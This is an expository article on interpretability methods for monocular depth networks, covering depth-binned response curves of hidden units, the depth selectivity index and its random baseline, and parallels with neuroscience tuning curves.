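# Hidden units in vision networks that respond to ranges of depth and other continuous quantities

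## Depth networks, hidden units and response curves

Monocular depth estimation means predicting, from a single photograph, how far away the surface at each pixel is. Neural networks have become good at it, and there is a small body of research on what the parts inside these networks compute. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) presents the activity of single hidden units as pictures, using a depth network that Junjie Hu and colleagues had published in 2019. In several images, Unit 5 in a late layer was clearly more active over the distant parts of the scene than over the near parts.

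You et al. take this to show that some hidden units are selective for a range of depths, so a person can describe what such a unit does by naming its range. Earlier studies of depth networks had looked for the pixels or objects in the input that matter to the output, which doesn't explain what happens inside the network. A few pictures are weak evidence for selectivity, however. The same paper also shows a unit that was active at several unrelated depths, and they report that most units in the original network are more like that unit than like Unit 5.

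### One image in, one depth per pixel out

A depth network takes a colour image and predicts a grid of distances, which can mean 307,200 predictions for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in real units such as metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown added constant. The networks that You and colleagues studied predict metric depth.

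A single image does not determine depth. In a simple camera, a point at depth Z and sideways offset X lands at image position x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. Doubling X and Z together leaves x unchanged, so a photo of a room looks the same as a photo of an exact half-size model taken from half the distance. Doubling f and Z together also leaves x unchanged, so a near object seen through a short lens can look like a far one seen through a long lens. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture containing only bare wall, which could have been taken from 1 m away or from 5 m.

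Networks get around this by relying on regularities in their training images. Liu and colleagues list shading, perspective, occlusion and defocus among the cues that older methods coded by hand and that trained networks learn from data. Because these regularities are specific to the training set, a network trained on indoor scenes fails on roads, and one trained on roads fails indoors. The sizes of things and the camera both differ between the two settings.

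### Units and activation maps

Most of the networks in this literature have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is usually an existing image-classification network. Its layers gradually lower the spatial resolution while increasing the number of values at each location. The decoder then raises the resolution, often using the encoder's intermediate layers to recover detail, until there is one depth value per pixel.

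A unit is one channel of a hidden layer. In a convolutional network, it works like a small filter that slides across the previous layer's output. At each location, the filter multiplies the nearby values by the same fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each image therefore produces a grid of values for the unit, called its activation map. The pictures of Unit 5 are activation maps drawn in colour.

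The network from Hu and colleagues adds two modules to this basic design. One fuses features from several scales, and the other, a refining module, then produces the final depth map. Unit 5 is in the layer after the fusion module, which You and colleagues label "MFF". They concentrated on that layer and the one after the decoder because both are close to the output. This is a sensible place to look for depth, but their main results therefore describe the late part of the network, where something resembling depth must already be present for the prediction to be right.

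### Two datasets and two measures

Two datasets recur throughout this work. NYU Depth V2 covers 464 indoor scenes, mostly homes and offices, recorded with a Kinect, a camera that measures both colour and depth. It has 1,449 densely labelled images and many more video frames. KITTI has about 22,000 images taken from a car in traffic, with depth measured by a laser scanner. The scanner returns a distance for only about 5% of the pixels in an image, so KITTI scores cover only those pixels.

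The first accuracy measure, δ1.25, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth p and true depth g differ by a factor of less than 1.25, meaning max(p/g, g/p) < 1.25. If the true depth is 4 m, any prediction between 3.2 m and 5 m passes. At 40 m, the passing range is 32 m to 50 m.

RMS error is the square root of the average squared difference between p and g, in metres, and lower is better. Far pixels dominate it because the same percentage error is larger in metres at greater distances. A 10% error is 0.2 m at 2 m and 5 m at 50 m, and after squaring, the second counts 625 times as much. This affects comparisons between datasets, as the scores that You and colleagues report for their unmodified starting networks show. The second network in the table is from Jin Han Lee and colleagues, also in 2019.

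| Network | Encoder | Dataset | δ1.25 | RMS error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | NYU Depth V2 | 0.849 | 0.443 |
| Hu and colleagues | SENet-154 | NYU Depth V2 | 0.874 | 0.409 |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | NYU Depth V2 | 0.885 | 0.392 |
| Lee and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | KITTI | 0.963 | 2.430 |

Lee's network has a larger share of pixels passing the δ1.25 test on KITTI than on indoor scenes. Its RMS error is still about six times larger on KITTI, because road scenes cover greater distances than rooms do.

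Newer models have since replaced these networks. Liu and colleagues describe current models that start from large vision transformers pre-trained on huge image collections, or from image-generating diffusion models, and are meant to handle any scene with one set of weights. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent designs, of which MoGe-3 reaches a δ1.25 of 0.973 on NYU Depth V2 without having trained on it. Even in the best result across seven benchmarks, however, 7.7% of images had fewer than half their pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Such failures are mostly errors of overall scale.

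### Response curves in brains and networks

A few activation maps can suggest that a unit responds to certain depths. To test this, You et al. divide the range of depths into consecutive intervals, called depth bins, and average the unit's activation over all pixels whose true depth falls in each bin. Plotting the averages in order of depth gives the unit's response curve.

Neuroscientists have drawn such plots for decades and call them tuning curves. In the textbook case, an experimenter shows an animal a striped pattern at one angle, records how strongly a neuron in the visual cortex fires, then turns the pattern a little and records again. Many neurons fire strongly around one angle and weakly elsewhere. If the stripes also drift, a neuron selective for direction has one peak in its curve, while a neuron selective only for orientation has two, because stripes at the same angle can drift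 in two opposite directions. A curve can change height without changing shape. In the simplest case that *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex* (2026) describes, the animal's running speed multiplies the whole curve by a single factor.

Some neurons have response curves for depth. One source of depth information is binocular disparity, the small difference in the position of an object's image between the left and right eyes. Another is motion parallax, which makes near objects shift across the view faster than far ones when an observer moves. Parallax works with one eye, and mice, whose eyes have little overlap in their fields of view, probably depend on it a good deal.

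In *A depth map of visual space in the primary visual cortex*, He, Colas Nieto and colleagues (2024) recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice running through a virtual environment where parallax was the depth cue. Shum and Reynolds (2024), in a summary with the same title, report that 51.4% of the neurons were depth-selective, with preferred distances (the peaks of their response curves) ranging from 5 cm to 640 cm. Each depth-selective neuron responded to a particular combination of running speed and visual motion speed, which together determine depth, and the selectivity vanished when the mice stood still. About two thirds of these neurons also had a preferred location, responding only to one part of the visual field. By contrast, a unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every location.

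Such a neuron might instead be tuned to a speed of visual motion, which corresponds to depth only while the mouse runs at a steady speed. Cypranowska et al. (2026) tested this in *Emergence of Locomotion-Invariant Representations of Depth from Motion Parallax* by comparing responses across running speeds. Many neurons shifted their preferred visual speed as the mouse sped up, in the way needed to keep responding to the same depth. Neurons in layer 5, a deeper layer of the cortex, did so over a wider range of speeds. This shift is much better evidence for depth tuning than a peaked response curve alone.

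Other findings show the limits of response curves, which describe how activity varies with a quantity but not how that activity arises. *A neural mechanism for detecting object motion during self-motion* (2022) reports neurons in macaques that prefer different depths under disparity and parallax. These neurons respond selectively to objects that move within the scene, so a label such as "tuned to near depths" would miss much of what they do. In cats, *Absolute Depth Sensitivity in Cat Primary Visual Cortex under Natural Viewing Conditions* (2016) describes neurons that stayed selective for depth with only one eye in use, and no single known mechanism accounted for this selectivity.

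The evidence from the networks is also weaker because of a difference in method. In their experiments, He and colleagues could set the depth of each virtual object, whereas You and colleagues averaged over ordinary photographs, where distant surfaces also tend to be higher in the picture and finer in texture.

### Range-selective and monotonic units

A response curve can be high at one end for two rather different reasons. Suppose depths run from 0 to 10 m in five bins, and three invented units have these average activations:

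| Unit | 0–2 m | 2–4 m | 4–6 m | 6–8 m | 8–10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Units A and B are range-selective because each responds strongly in one limited range of depths and weakly elsewhere. Unit C is monotonic because its response rises steadily with depth. All three reach the same maximum response.

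B and C would look alike in a few activation maps, bright in the distance and dim up close. The pictures of Unit 5 and the description "more active in distant regions" fit either one, so we need the whole response curve to tell which kind of unit it is.

If activations matched these averages exactly, unit C alone would identify the depth bin of every pixel. An activation of 1.4, for example, would mean 6 to 8 m. In unit A, an activation of 0.1 could mean either the nearest bin or the farthest. Covering the full range of depths therefore takes many range-selective units, while a single monotonic unit could in principle be enough. A peaked curve makes a unit easy to label, but it doesn't show how much about depth can be inferred from the unit's activity.

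Depth can also be decoded from a group of cells even if no single cell has been shown to have a clear response curve. Gunay (2025), in *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex*, predicted the depth of objects in photographs from the joint activity at 576 recording sites in two monkeys, with a correlation of 0.71. This result is compatible with peaked curves, sloping curves or a mixture.

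### Why depth is unlike an object category

Before this work, the best-known method for labelling hidden units used categories. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues used images in which people had outlined and named the objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and kept only the locations where the activation exceeded a high threshold. They then compared this region with the outlined region for each concept, dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. They labelled the unit with the concept that had the best overlap across the dataset, provided the overlap was large enough, so a unit whose strong activations fell mostly on lamps was labelled a lamp detector.

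Depth does not fit this scheme neatly because its values have a natural order, whereas categories such as lamps, dogs and curtains can be plotted in any order. If the depth bins were shuffled, a plot would no longer distinguish range-selective units from monotonic ones. Order also affects how serious a mistake is, since taking 4 m for 5 m is a smaller error than taking it for 40 m. Liu and colleagues note that standard classification ignores this difference when a network predicts depth by choosing among bins.

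Neighbouring depths also look alike. A surface at 3.9 m looks almost identical to the same surface at 4.1 m, even though a boundary at 4 m puts them in different bins. A unit that responds to one will nearly always respond to the other. Responding to both bins therefore doesn't show that the unit represents two separate concepts, whereas responding to both lamps and dogs might.

The analyst chooses the bins. Liu and colleagues describe two common ways to divide the range from a nearest depth α to a farthest depth β into K bins. Uniform bins have edges at t_i = α + (β − α)i/K. Space-increasing bins, which Huan Fu and colleagues introduced for depth networks in 2018, have edges at t_i = exp(log α + i·log(β/α)/K), so each edge is a constant multiple of the one before. With α = 1 m, β = 16 m and K = 4, the uniform edges are at 1, 4.75, 8.5, 12.25 and 16 m, and the space-increasing edges are at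 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 m.

A unit that is active only between 8 and 16 m fills exactly one bin under the second scheme, so its curve has a single sharp peak. Under the first scheme, the same unit is fully active in two bins and slightly active in a third, so its curve looks broad. You et al. use 64 space-increasing bins, which give finer resolution to near depths and suit a task where δ1.25 also measures errors as ratios. However, how selective a unit appears will depend partly on that choice.

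## Measuring how a unit responds to each range of depth

To plot a response curve, you need a trained network and a set of images with known depths. The network needs no further training. For one hidden unit, You and colleagues get the curve in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and keep the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the depth map, so that every pixel has both an activation and a true depth.
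3. Sort the true depths into bins.
4. For each bin, make a mask of each image: a grid with a 1 at every pixel whose depth falls in that bin and a 0 everywhere else.
5. Average the unit's activation over all the pixels marked 1, pooling the pixels of all the images.

The enlargement in step 2 uses bilinear interpolation. Each new value is a weighted average of the four nearest old values, and closer ones count for more. A pixel halfway between two locations with activations of 0 and 2 gets a value of 1.

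For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had enlarged activation maps in the same way but kept only the locations in each unit's top 0.5% of activations. Averaging suits depth better because it also uses the weaker activations. If a unit's response rises gently from 1 m to 10 m, the averages show the slope, whereas a high threshold would keep only locations near 10 m.

In symbols, the average response of a unit in bin d is

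R_d = Σ_i S(Ã_i ⊙ M_i,d) / Σ_i S(M_i,d)

The index i runs over all N images in the dataset. Ã_i is the unit's enlarged activation map for image i, and M_i,d is the mask of bin d for that image. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication of two grids, and S adds up all the values in a grid. Multiplying by the mask sets every activation outside the bin to zero, so the top of the fraction is the unit's total activation inside the bin. The bottom is the number of pixels in the bin.

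This formula can be applied to quantities besides depth and to other kinds of network, because it requires only a grid of activations and a label for each pixel. In *Disentangled Latent Transformer for Interpretable Monocular Height Estimation*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022) used it on a network that predicts the height of buildings and trees from aerial images. They made one set of masks from ranges of height and another from categories such as ground and building, so each unit got two sets of averages. Their network was a transformer, unlike the convolutional networks discussed so far.

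### Bins that widen with distance

In the 64 space-increasing bins that You and colleagues use, the ratio between neighbouring edges depends on the range of depths. For a range of 1 to 10 m, it is 10^(1/64), or about 1.037. The first bin therefore runs from 1 m to about 1.037 m, so it is roughly 4 cm wide, and the last is roughly 35 cm wide. Half of the bins lie between 1 m and 3.16 m. Uniform bins would be about 14 cm wide, and only 15 of them would fit between those depths.

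Fu, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Ordinal Regression Network for Monocular Depth Estimation*, devised this spacing for a different purpose, which was to train a network to predict depth by placing each pixel in one of a series of intervals. An image carries less information about distant surfaces, so errors there tend to be larger and would dominate the training if the intervals were uniform. Using wider intervals at greater distances reduces the weight of those errors. On KITTI, one version of the network reached a δ1.25 of 0.915 with space-increasing intervals and 0.900 with uniform ones.

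The spacing formula takes the logarithm of the nearest depth, which is undefined if that depth is zero. Fu and colleagues therefore add a constant to both ends of the range so that it starts at 1.0, and subtract it from the predicted depths. For example, a range of 0 to 10 m becomes 1 to 11 m, and the bins widen with depth from about 4 cm to 40 cm.

You et al. chose 64 bins for convenience. Most layers in depth networks have a power-of-two number of units, which makes it simple to give each unit its own bin when You et al. later train units to respond to assigned ranges. Fu et al. found that their network's δ1.25 stayed between 0.908 and 0.915 with 40 to 120 intervals. This suggests that training is not very sensitive to the number of intervals within that range, but Fu et al. did not examine hidden units, so we don't know whether response curves would be equally stable.

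### An example by hand

This example uses three space-increasing bins, with edges at 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, and two invented images of six pixels each. The unit's activation maps are already the same size as the depth maps.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, depth (m) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Image A, activation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
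| Image B, depth (m) | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Image B, activation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

For the bin from 2 to 4 m, the mask of image A has a 1 at pixels 2 and 3, and the mask of image B has a 1 at pixel 5 only. The activations there are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. They add up to 4.2, and dividing by three pixels gives 1.4. The other bins work the same way:

| Bin | Sum in A | Pixels in A | Sum in B | Pixels in B | Average response |
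|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 |
| 2–4 m | 2.4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 4.2 / 3 = 1.4 |
| 4–8 m | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 |

The response curve is 0.2, 1.4, 0.3. It has one peak, in the middle bin, so the unit counts as range-selective for 2 to 4 m.

### The networks and layers

You and colleagues applied the procedure mainly to the 2019 depth network used for the pictures of Unit 5. Hu, Ozay and colleagues first described this network in a 2018 preprint of *Revisiting Single Image Depth Estimation*. Its input is an image of 304 by 228 pixels. The encoder produces features at four scales, from a quarter of the image's width and height down to a thirty-second.

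Two modules then process these features. The decoder enlarges the coarsest features in four stages to produce layer D, which has 64 units at half the image's width and height. The fusion module enlarges the features from all four scales to that same size and merges them into layer MFF, which also has 64 units. Together the two layers produce 128 activation maps of 152 by 114 values. The refining module computes the final depth map from these maps alone, so all the image information the network uses to predict depth must pass through them.

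Each of these units also ends with a step that replaces negative values with zero, so its activations are never negative. An average close to zero therefore means that the unit was inactive almost everywhere in that bin.

The procedure was applied to two versions of the network, one with a ResNet-50 encoder and one with the larger SENet-154. It was also applied to two layers inside the refining module, and to four layers of Lee's network on both NYU Depth V2 and KITTI. On KITTI, the averages cover only the pixels with a laser reading.

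### The curves they found

Some of the 128 units respond more strongly in a limited range of depth, and the range differs from unit to unit. But the typical curves that You and colleagues show aren't selective for a single range. Their supplement plots all 128 curves for each version of the network, once from training images and once from test images, so readers can check that the curves shown weren't chosen for their tidiness.

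A unit may be useful even if its curve shows no clear range. Hu and colleagues added the fusion module to restore fine detail to the depth map, because earlier networks blurred the boundaries of objects. A unit in layer MFF that is active along edges at every distance could have a flat depth curve and still matter a good deal for the prediction. The averages can't distinguish such a unit from one that contributes nothing.

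### What an average hides

An average response of 1.0 can mean that every pixel in the bin has an activation of about 1.0, or that a tenth of the pixels have an activation of 10 and the rest are at zero. The curve is the same in both cases, but in the second the unit does not respond to nine out of ten pixels at its supposed depth.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that comparing average activations made supposed object detectors look much more selective than they were. They recorded activations for 721,536 photographs in AlexNet, an early image-classification network, and scored more than 5,000 of its units with several measures. One measure compared a unit's average activation for a category with its average for everything else. The highest-scoring units missed many images of their category, responded to many images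 of other categories, or both.

Their remedy also applies to depth. Plotting individual activations as points, instead of only their average, shows the spread in each bin. Choosing an activation threshold then gives two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of pixels inside the bin with activations above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, which is the same share for pixels outside the bin.

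With 64 bins, even a unit with a low false-alarm rate can have most of its strongly activated pixels outside its bin. If the bins hold equal numbers of pixels, a unit with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has only about 20% of its strongly activated pixels in its bin, because there are 63 times as many pixels outside it. This overstates the problem if most false alarms come from neighbouring bins, where the depth is nearly the same, so it helps to check which bins they come from.

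Pooling pixels also gives more weight to images with more pixels in a bin. In the hand-worked example, image B supplies four of the five pixels in the far bin, so the average of 0.3 mostly reflects image B. Averaging within each image and then across the two images gives (0.9 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.525. In real data, a single photograph of a long corridor can outweigh dozens of pictures in which a distant wall is just visible through a doorway. Computing the curve both ways shows whether this imbalance affects the result. But the per-image average gives an image with three pixels in a bin as much weight as one with three thousand.

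Measurements are least reliable in the far bins, because few images contain such large depths. *Deep Learning-based Depth Estimation Methods from Monocular Image and Videos*, a 2024 survey, notes that depths in both indoor and outdoor datasets have a long-tailed distribution, with relatively few pixels at large depths. Making the bins wider as depth increases partly compensates for this.

The number of pixels in a bin overstates how much independent data it contains, because neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other. The usual test set for NYU Depth V2 has 654 images, which at 152 by 114 pixels makes about 11 million pixels, or an average of 177,000 per bin. But a far bin with thousands of pixels may reflect only a handful of rooms. The larger training set has the same problem. It has 50,688 images, according to You's code release, *InterpretableMDE*, but they come from only 249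 scenes, or about 200 images per scene.

A useful check is to recompute the curve many times, leaving out different scenes each time. If a peak depends on one or two rooms, it will disappear when those rooms are left out. Comparing the curves for training and test images is a simpler version of the same check, since the test images come from scenes not used in training.

The number of bins can also affect which peaks appear in the curve. Two narrow peaks can merge into one broad peak when there are few bins, and a peak can appear by chance when there are so many that some hold only a few images. Recomputing the curve with 32 and 128 bins, and with the edges moved by half a bin, shows which peaks don't depend on the choice of bins.

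Enlarging the activation maps with bilinear interpolation mixes activations across the boundaries of objects, which blurs the curve. For example, a unit might be active on a chair at 2 m and inactive on the wall behind it at 6 m. After interpolation, some wall pixels next to the chair get part of the chair's activation, which slightly raises the unit's average activation at 6 m.

Blurring probably has little effect on layers D and MFF. Hu and colleagues shrink the training depth maps to 152 by 114 pixels, and the maps of these two layers do not need to be enlarged to match. The effect would be serious in the last layer of the ResNet-50 encoder, whose maps have only 10 by 8 values, each covering about 30 by 28 pixels of the input image. To find out how much blurring matters, one can shrink the depth map to the size of the activation map instead, or leave out pixels near boundaries, and see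 whether the curve gets narrower.

The last choice is whether to sort pixels by true or predicted depth. You et al. use true depth for their response curves, but in some of their pictures they compare a unit's activation map with the pixels whose predicted depth falls in the unit's bin. In the ResNet-50 version, about 15% of predictions are off by a factor of 1.25 or more, which is at least six bins when 64 bins cover 1 to 10 m.

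Suppose a unit is active wherever the network predicts 3 m, and the network predicts 3 m for a wall that is 5 m away. Sorting by true depth puts the unit's activity on that wall in the 5 m bin, which makes the curve broader than sorting by predicted depth would. Plotting both curves shows whether the unit's activity follows true depth or predicted depth more closely. But the network computes its prediction from the units in layers D and MFF, so their activity inevitably agrees with the prediction to some extent. A sharp curve against predicted depth is therefore weaker evidence that a unit tracks the real distance of surfaces than a sharp curve against true depth.

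## Scoring a unit's selectivity with one number

Layers D and MFF of Hu's network have 128 units between them, so comparing two versions of the network by eye means judging 256 response curves. You and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number, which they call the unit's depth selectivity. Let R_max be the largest of the unit's bin averages, ignoring minus signs, and let R_rest be the mean of all the others, also ignoring minus signs. Then

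depth selectivity = (R_max − R_rest) / (R_max + R_rest)

A unit that responds in only one bin scores 1, and a unit with the same average in every bin scores 0. The three invented units from the earlier five-bin example fall in between. Unit A peaks at 1.8 in the middle bin, and its other four averages have a mean of 0.175, so its score is 1.625 / 1.975, or 0.82. Unit B, which peaks in the farthest bin, scores 0.87. Unit C, whose response rises steadily with depth, scores 0.38.

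The score depends only on the ratio of R_max to R_rest. A score of 1/3 means that the largest average is twice the mean of the others. At 0.5 it is three times that mean, at 0.8 nine times, and at 0.9 nineteen times. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore reflects a much bigger change in the curve than an increase from 0.3 to 0.4.

You et al. take the absolute value of each average activation so that the formula also works for units that can have negative activations, such as those that end in an ELU function. This can hide a unit's selectivity. If a unit averages −0.9 in 63 bins and 0.9 in the remaining one, its curve has a single sharp peak, but all 64 absolute values are equal, so it scores 0. Layers D and MFF avoid this problem because their activations are never negative.

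### A formula from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used indices of this form. To score a neuron's selectivity for the direction of motion, they typically take its response to its preferred direction, subtract its response to the opposite direction, and divide by the sum of the two responses.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the index to image classifiers. They averaged a unit's activation map for each image, then averaged the results over all test images of the same class, such as dogs or trucks. The class with the highest average replaces the preferred direction. Since classes, unlike directions, have no opposites, they compared this class with the mean over all the other classes and called the result class selectivity. You et al. replaced the classes with depth bins and averaged over pixels instead of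 images.

Averaging the responses to the alternatives makes sense for classes. With depth bins, however, a response in an adjacent bin, which is almost unavoidable, lowers the score as much as an equally strong response at the far end of the range.

Morcos et al. also warn that the index is an imperfect measure of how much information a unit carries. A unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

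### The random baseline

To judge whether a score is high, we need to know what a meaningless curve would score. In their supplement, You and colleagues assume that a unit's N bin averages are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some upper limit b. They then derive the expected score:

1. The largest average is at most x only if all N averages are at most x, which has probability (x/b)^N.
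2. It follows that the largest average has an expected value of bN/(N + 1).
3. The N averages have an expected total of bN/2. Subtracting the largest and dividing by N − 1 gives the expected mean of the others, which is bN/(2(N + 1)).
4. This is exactly half the expected value of the largest, so the score is (1 − 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The result doesn't depend on b or on the number of bins. But the last step isn't exact, because it puts the two expected values into the formula. The expected score is the average of the formula's result over all random curves, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

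The exact expected score follows from the fact that, given the largest average, each of the others is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and that value. The ratio q = R_rest / R_max therefore behaves like the mean of N − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the score is (1 − q) / (1 + q). With two bins, q is just one such number, and the expected score is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. With 64 bins, q stays close to 1/2 and the expected score is about 0.334. So the slip makes almost no difference at 64 bins, though it would matter for a quantity with only two or three.

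The assumed distribution of the random numbers matters much more. If the 64 averages are equally likely to fall anywhere between b/2 and b, the expected score drops to about 0.14. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, it rises to about 0.66. Both scores come from numbers unrelated to depth. Unlike these random numbers, real bin averages aren't independent, because neighbouring depths look alike.

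### Scores for known curves

Applying the formula to curves of known shape helps show what it measures. The curves below are invented and have 64 bins each. Their scores are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

| Curve | Depth selectivity |
|---|---|
| Straight ramp: 1, 2, 3, … 64 | exactly 1/3 |
| The same 64 values in a random order | exactly 1/3 |
| 1 in half of the bins, 0 in the other half | 0.34 |
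| 0 in the nearer half, then a straight rise | 0.61 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 bins | 0.88 |
| The same bell curve plus a constant of half its peak | 0.45 |
| Two separate single-bin peaks of equal height | 0.97 |

The score does not depend on the order of the bins, so shuffling the ramp does not change its score. The unshuffled ramp is perfectly linear in depth, measured by bin number, yet it scores almost the same as the average random curve.

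A unit that responds to two separate ranges can score higher than one that responds to a single range. If a unit is equally active in k of the 64 bins and inactive in the rest, its score is (64 − k) / (62 + k), wherever those bins are. With bins covering 1 to 10 m, a unit that responds evenly from 3 to 4 m is active in about eight bins and scores 0.80. A unit that responds in one bin near 1.5 m and another near 8 m scores 0.97, although "3 to 4 m" is a much simpler description.

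A unit can score almost as high for a second category as for its best one. Gale and colleagues computed class selectivity for the best and second-best class of each unit in AlexNet. In one layer, the average was 0.844 for the best class and 0.821 for the second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. For depth, a close second-best score is not a problem if it belongs to the neighbouring bin, but if it belongs to a bin several metres away, the unit may not be selective for a single range.

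Adding a constant to the bell curve nearly halves its score without changing its shape. The next layer can cancel the constant by adjusting its bias, so units with and without the constant could be equally useful to the network. Gale et al. give an extreme invented example of a unit that is strongly active for every class but always slightly more active for one of them. The images that activate it most all belong to that class, but its score is only 0.06.

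They also show the opposite failure, in which a unit that is silent for every image except one scores 1.0, the same as a unit that responds strongly to every member of a class and to nothing else. Likewise, a unit that is active at a single pixel in the whole dataset has a depth selectivity of 1. In another AlexNet layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had a class selectivity above 0.9, yet they found no good object detectors there. Many units are silent for most images, which keeps the mean of the other classes low.

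### Scores of ordinarily trained networks

You et al. report these average scores for networks trained in the usual way, only to predict depth. The layer closest to the output comes last in each group.

| Network and dataset | Layer | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, ResNet-50, NYU Depth V2 | D and MFF | 0.4617 | 0.4286 |
| | First refining layer | 0.4877 | 0.4531 |
| | Second refining layer | 0.4712 | 0.4399 |
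| Hu, SENet-154, NYU Depth V2 | D and MFF | 0.4906 | 0.4691 |
| | First refining layer | 0.5306 | 0.5068 |
| | Second refining layer | 0.4404 | 0.4095 |
| Lee, NYU Depth V2 | upconv3 | 0.5476 | 0.4390 |
| | upconv2 | 0.5271 | 0.4262 |
| | upconv1 | 0.6763 | 0.5507 |
| | iconv1 | 0.5202 | 0.3799 |
| Lee, KITTI | upconv3 | 0.5192 | 0.4795 |
| | upconv2 | 0.4919 | 0.4181 |
| | upconv1 | 0.7128 | 0.5988 |
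| | iconv1 | 0.5000 | 0.4319 |

Every average is above 1/3, which You et al. take as a sign that these networks have some depth selectivity. If their assumption about random curves holds, chance alone can't explain the gap, because the scores of single units would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 and the average of 128 units would hardly ever reach 0.35. Still, a score of 0.43 only means that the largest bin average is about 2.5 times the mean of the others.

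In Lee's network, selectivity is highest in upconv1 on both datasets and falls again in iconv1, the last layer before the final convolution, so it does not rise steadily towards the output. This could reflect a real difference in what the layers represent, or the units in some layers could simply have a larger constant in their responses. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

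Scores are lower on test images in every row of the table. The units may follow the network's own estimate of depth, which agrees less well with the true depth in unfamiliar scenes. This is a more likely explanation than noise, because the test sets are smaller and noisier bin averages tend to make the largest one stand out more, which would raise the scores. A result from CSPN, a related network, fits this explanation. CSPN receives some measured depths along with the image, so it has less to estimate. You et al. found that its average score was 0.4022 on training images and 0.4213 on test images.

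Monotonic units can also score above 1/3, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. If a unit's activation equals the depth in metres, its curve bends upward when plotted by bin, because the bins widen with distance. If the 64 bins cover 1 to 10 m, this unit scores 0.44, slightly more than the ResNet-50 average for layers D and MFF on test images. If they cover 1 to 80 m, it scores 0.64, more than the test average of any layer in the table. An average of 0.43 therefore doesn't show that a network's units are range-selective. The evidence for range-selective units in these networks is in the plotted curves, some of which peak in a limited range. Comparing scores between indoor and road scenes is also risky, because the same unit's score can change with the depth range the bins cover.

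An untrained copy of the network, with the same layers but random weights, would probably make a better baseline than random numbers, but You et al. do not report one. Its curves, computed from the same photographs with the same bins, would show any selectivity that comes from the images and the architecture alone. For example, distant surfaces have finer texture, and even a random filter may respond to that.

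The score of a network with random weights is hard to guess. If its units responded almost equally at all depths, with averages spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, they would score about 0.09, and the trained network's 0.43 would look more impressive than it does against 1/3. But if many of its units were inactive nearly everywhere, a few stray activations could give them high scores. The test takes little compute, and repeating it with several sets of random weights would show how much the baseline varies.

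### Correlation and fitted curves

An alternative score is the linear correlation between a unit's activation and the quantity. This is 1 for a straight ramp but about 0 for a bell curve in the middle of the range, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. Moving the peak of the table's bell curve to bin 8 gives a correlation of −0.47, which is still weaker than the ramp's.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen showed how much scoring units by linear correlation can distort a result. They gave 17 language models sentences of the form "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and recorded the activation of hidden units at the number. When they ranked the units by linear correlation with n, none of the top units in any model had a bell-shaped curve. One could easily have concluded from this ranking that language models represent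 number only with monotonic units.

They then ranked the same units by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and then fall, predicted their activations. They fitted the curve to half of the numbers and tested it on the other half. Among the 30 best units in each model, they counted a unit as bell-shaped if the quadratic explained over 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did, and if its turning point lay between 5 and 36. The share of bell-shaped units ranged from 0 to 43%, and even the six models with none in the top 30 had many further down the ranking. Wu and colleagues point out that the exact shares depend on the thresholds. The linear ranking fails to pick out bell-shaped units whatever the thresholds, because a quadratic can add little to the fit for a unit with a high linear correlation.

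The quadratic ranking is not quite "shape-agnostic", the term Wu et al. use for it. A quadratic fits broad hills well but explains only about 15% of the variation in the narrow bell curve from the table, so sharply peaked units would rank low. Depth selectivity instead favours narrow peaks, and a straight ramp with no negative values can't score above about 0.34. If the top units by depth selectivity are all sharply peaked, that may reflect the measure's bias, just as broad hills at the top of the quadratic ranking may.

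One can also fit a bell curve directly, using four parameters: a constant, a height, a preferred depth and a width. Unlike depth selectivity, the fit separates the constant from the peak. A response curve with two distant peaks fits badly. A ramp can still fit well as one side of a very wide bell, so the preferred depth should be required to lie inside the measured range.

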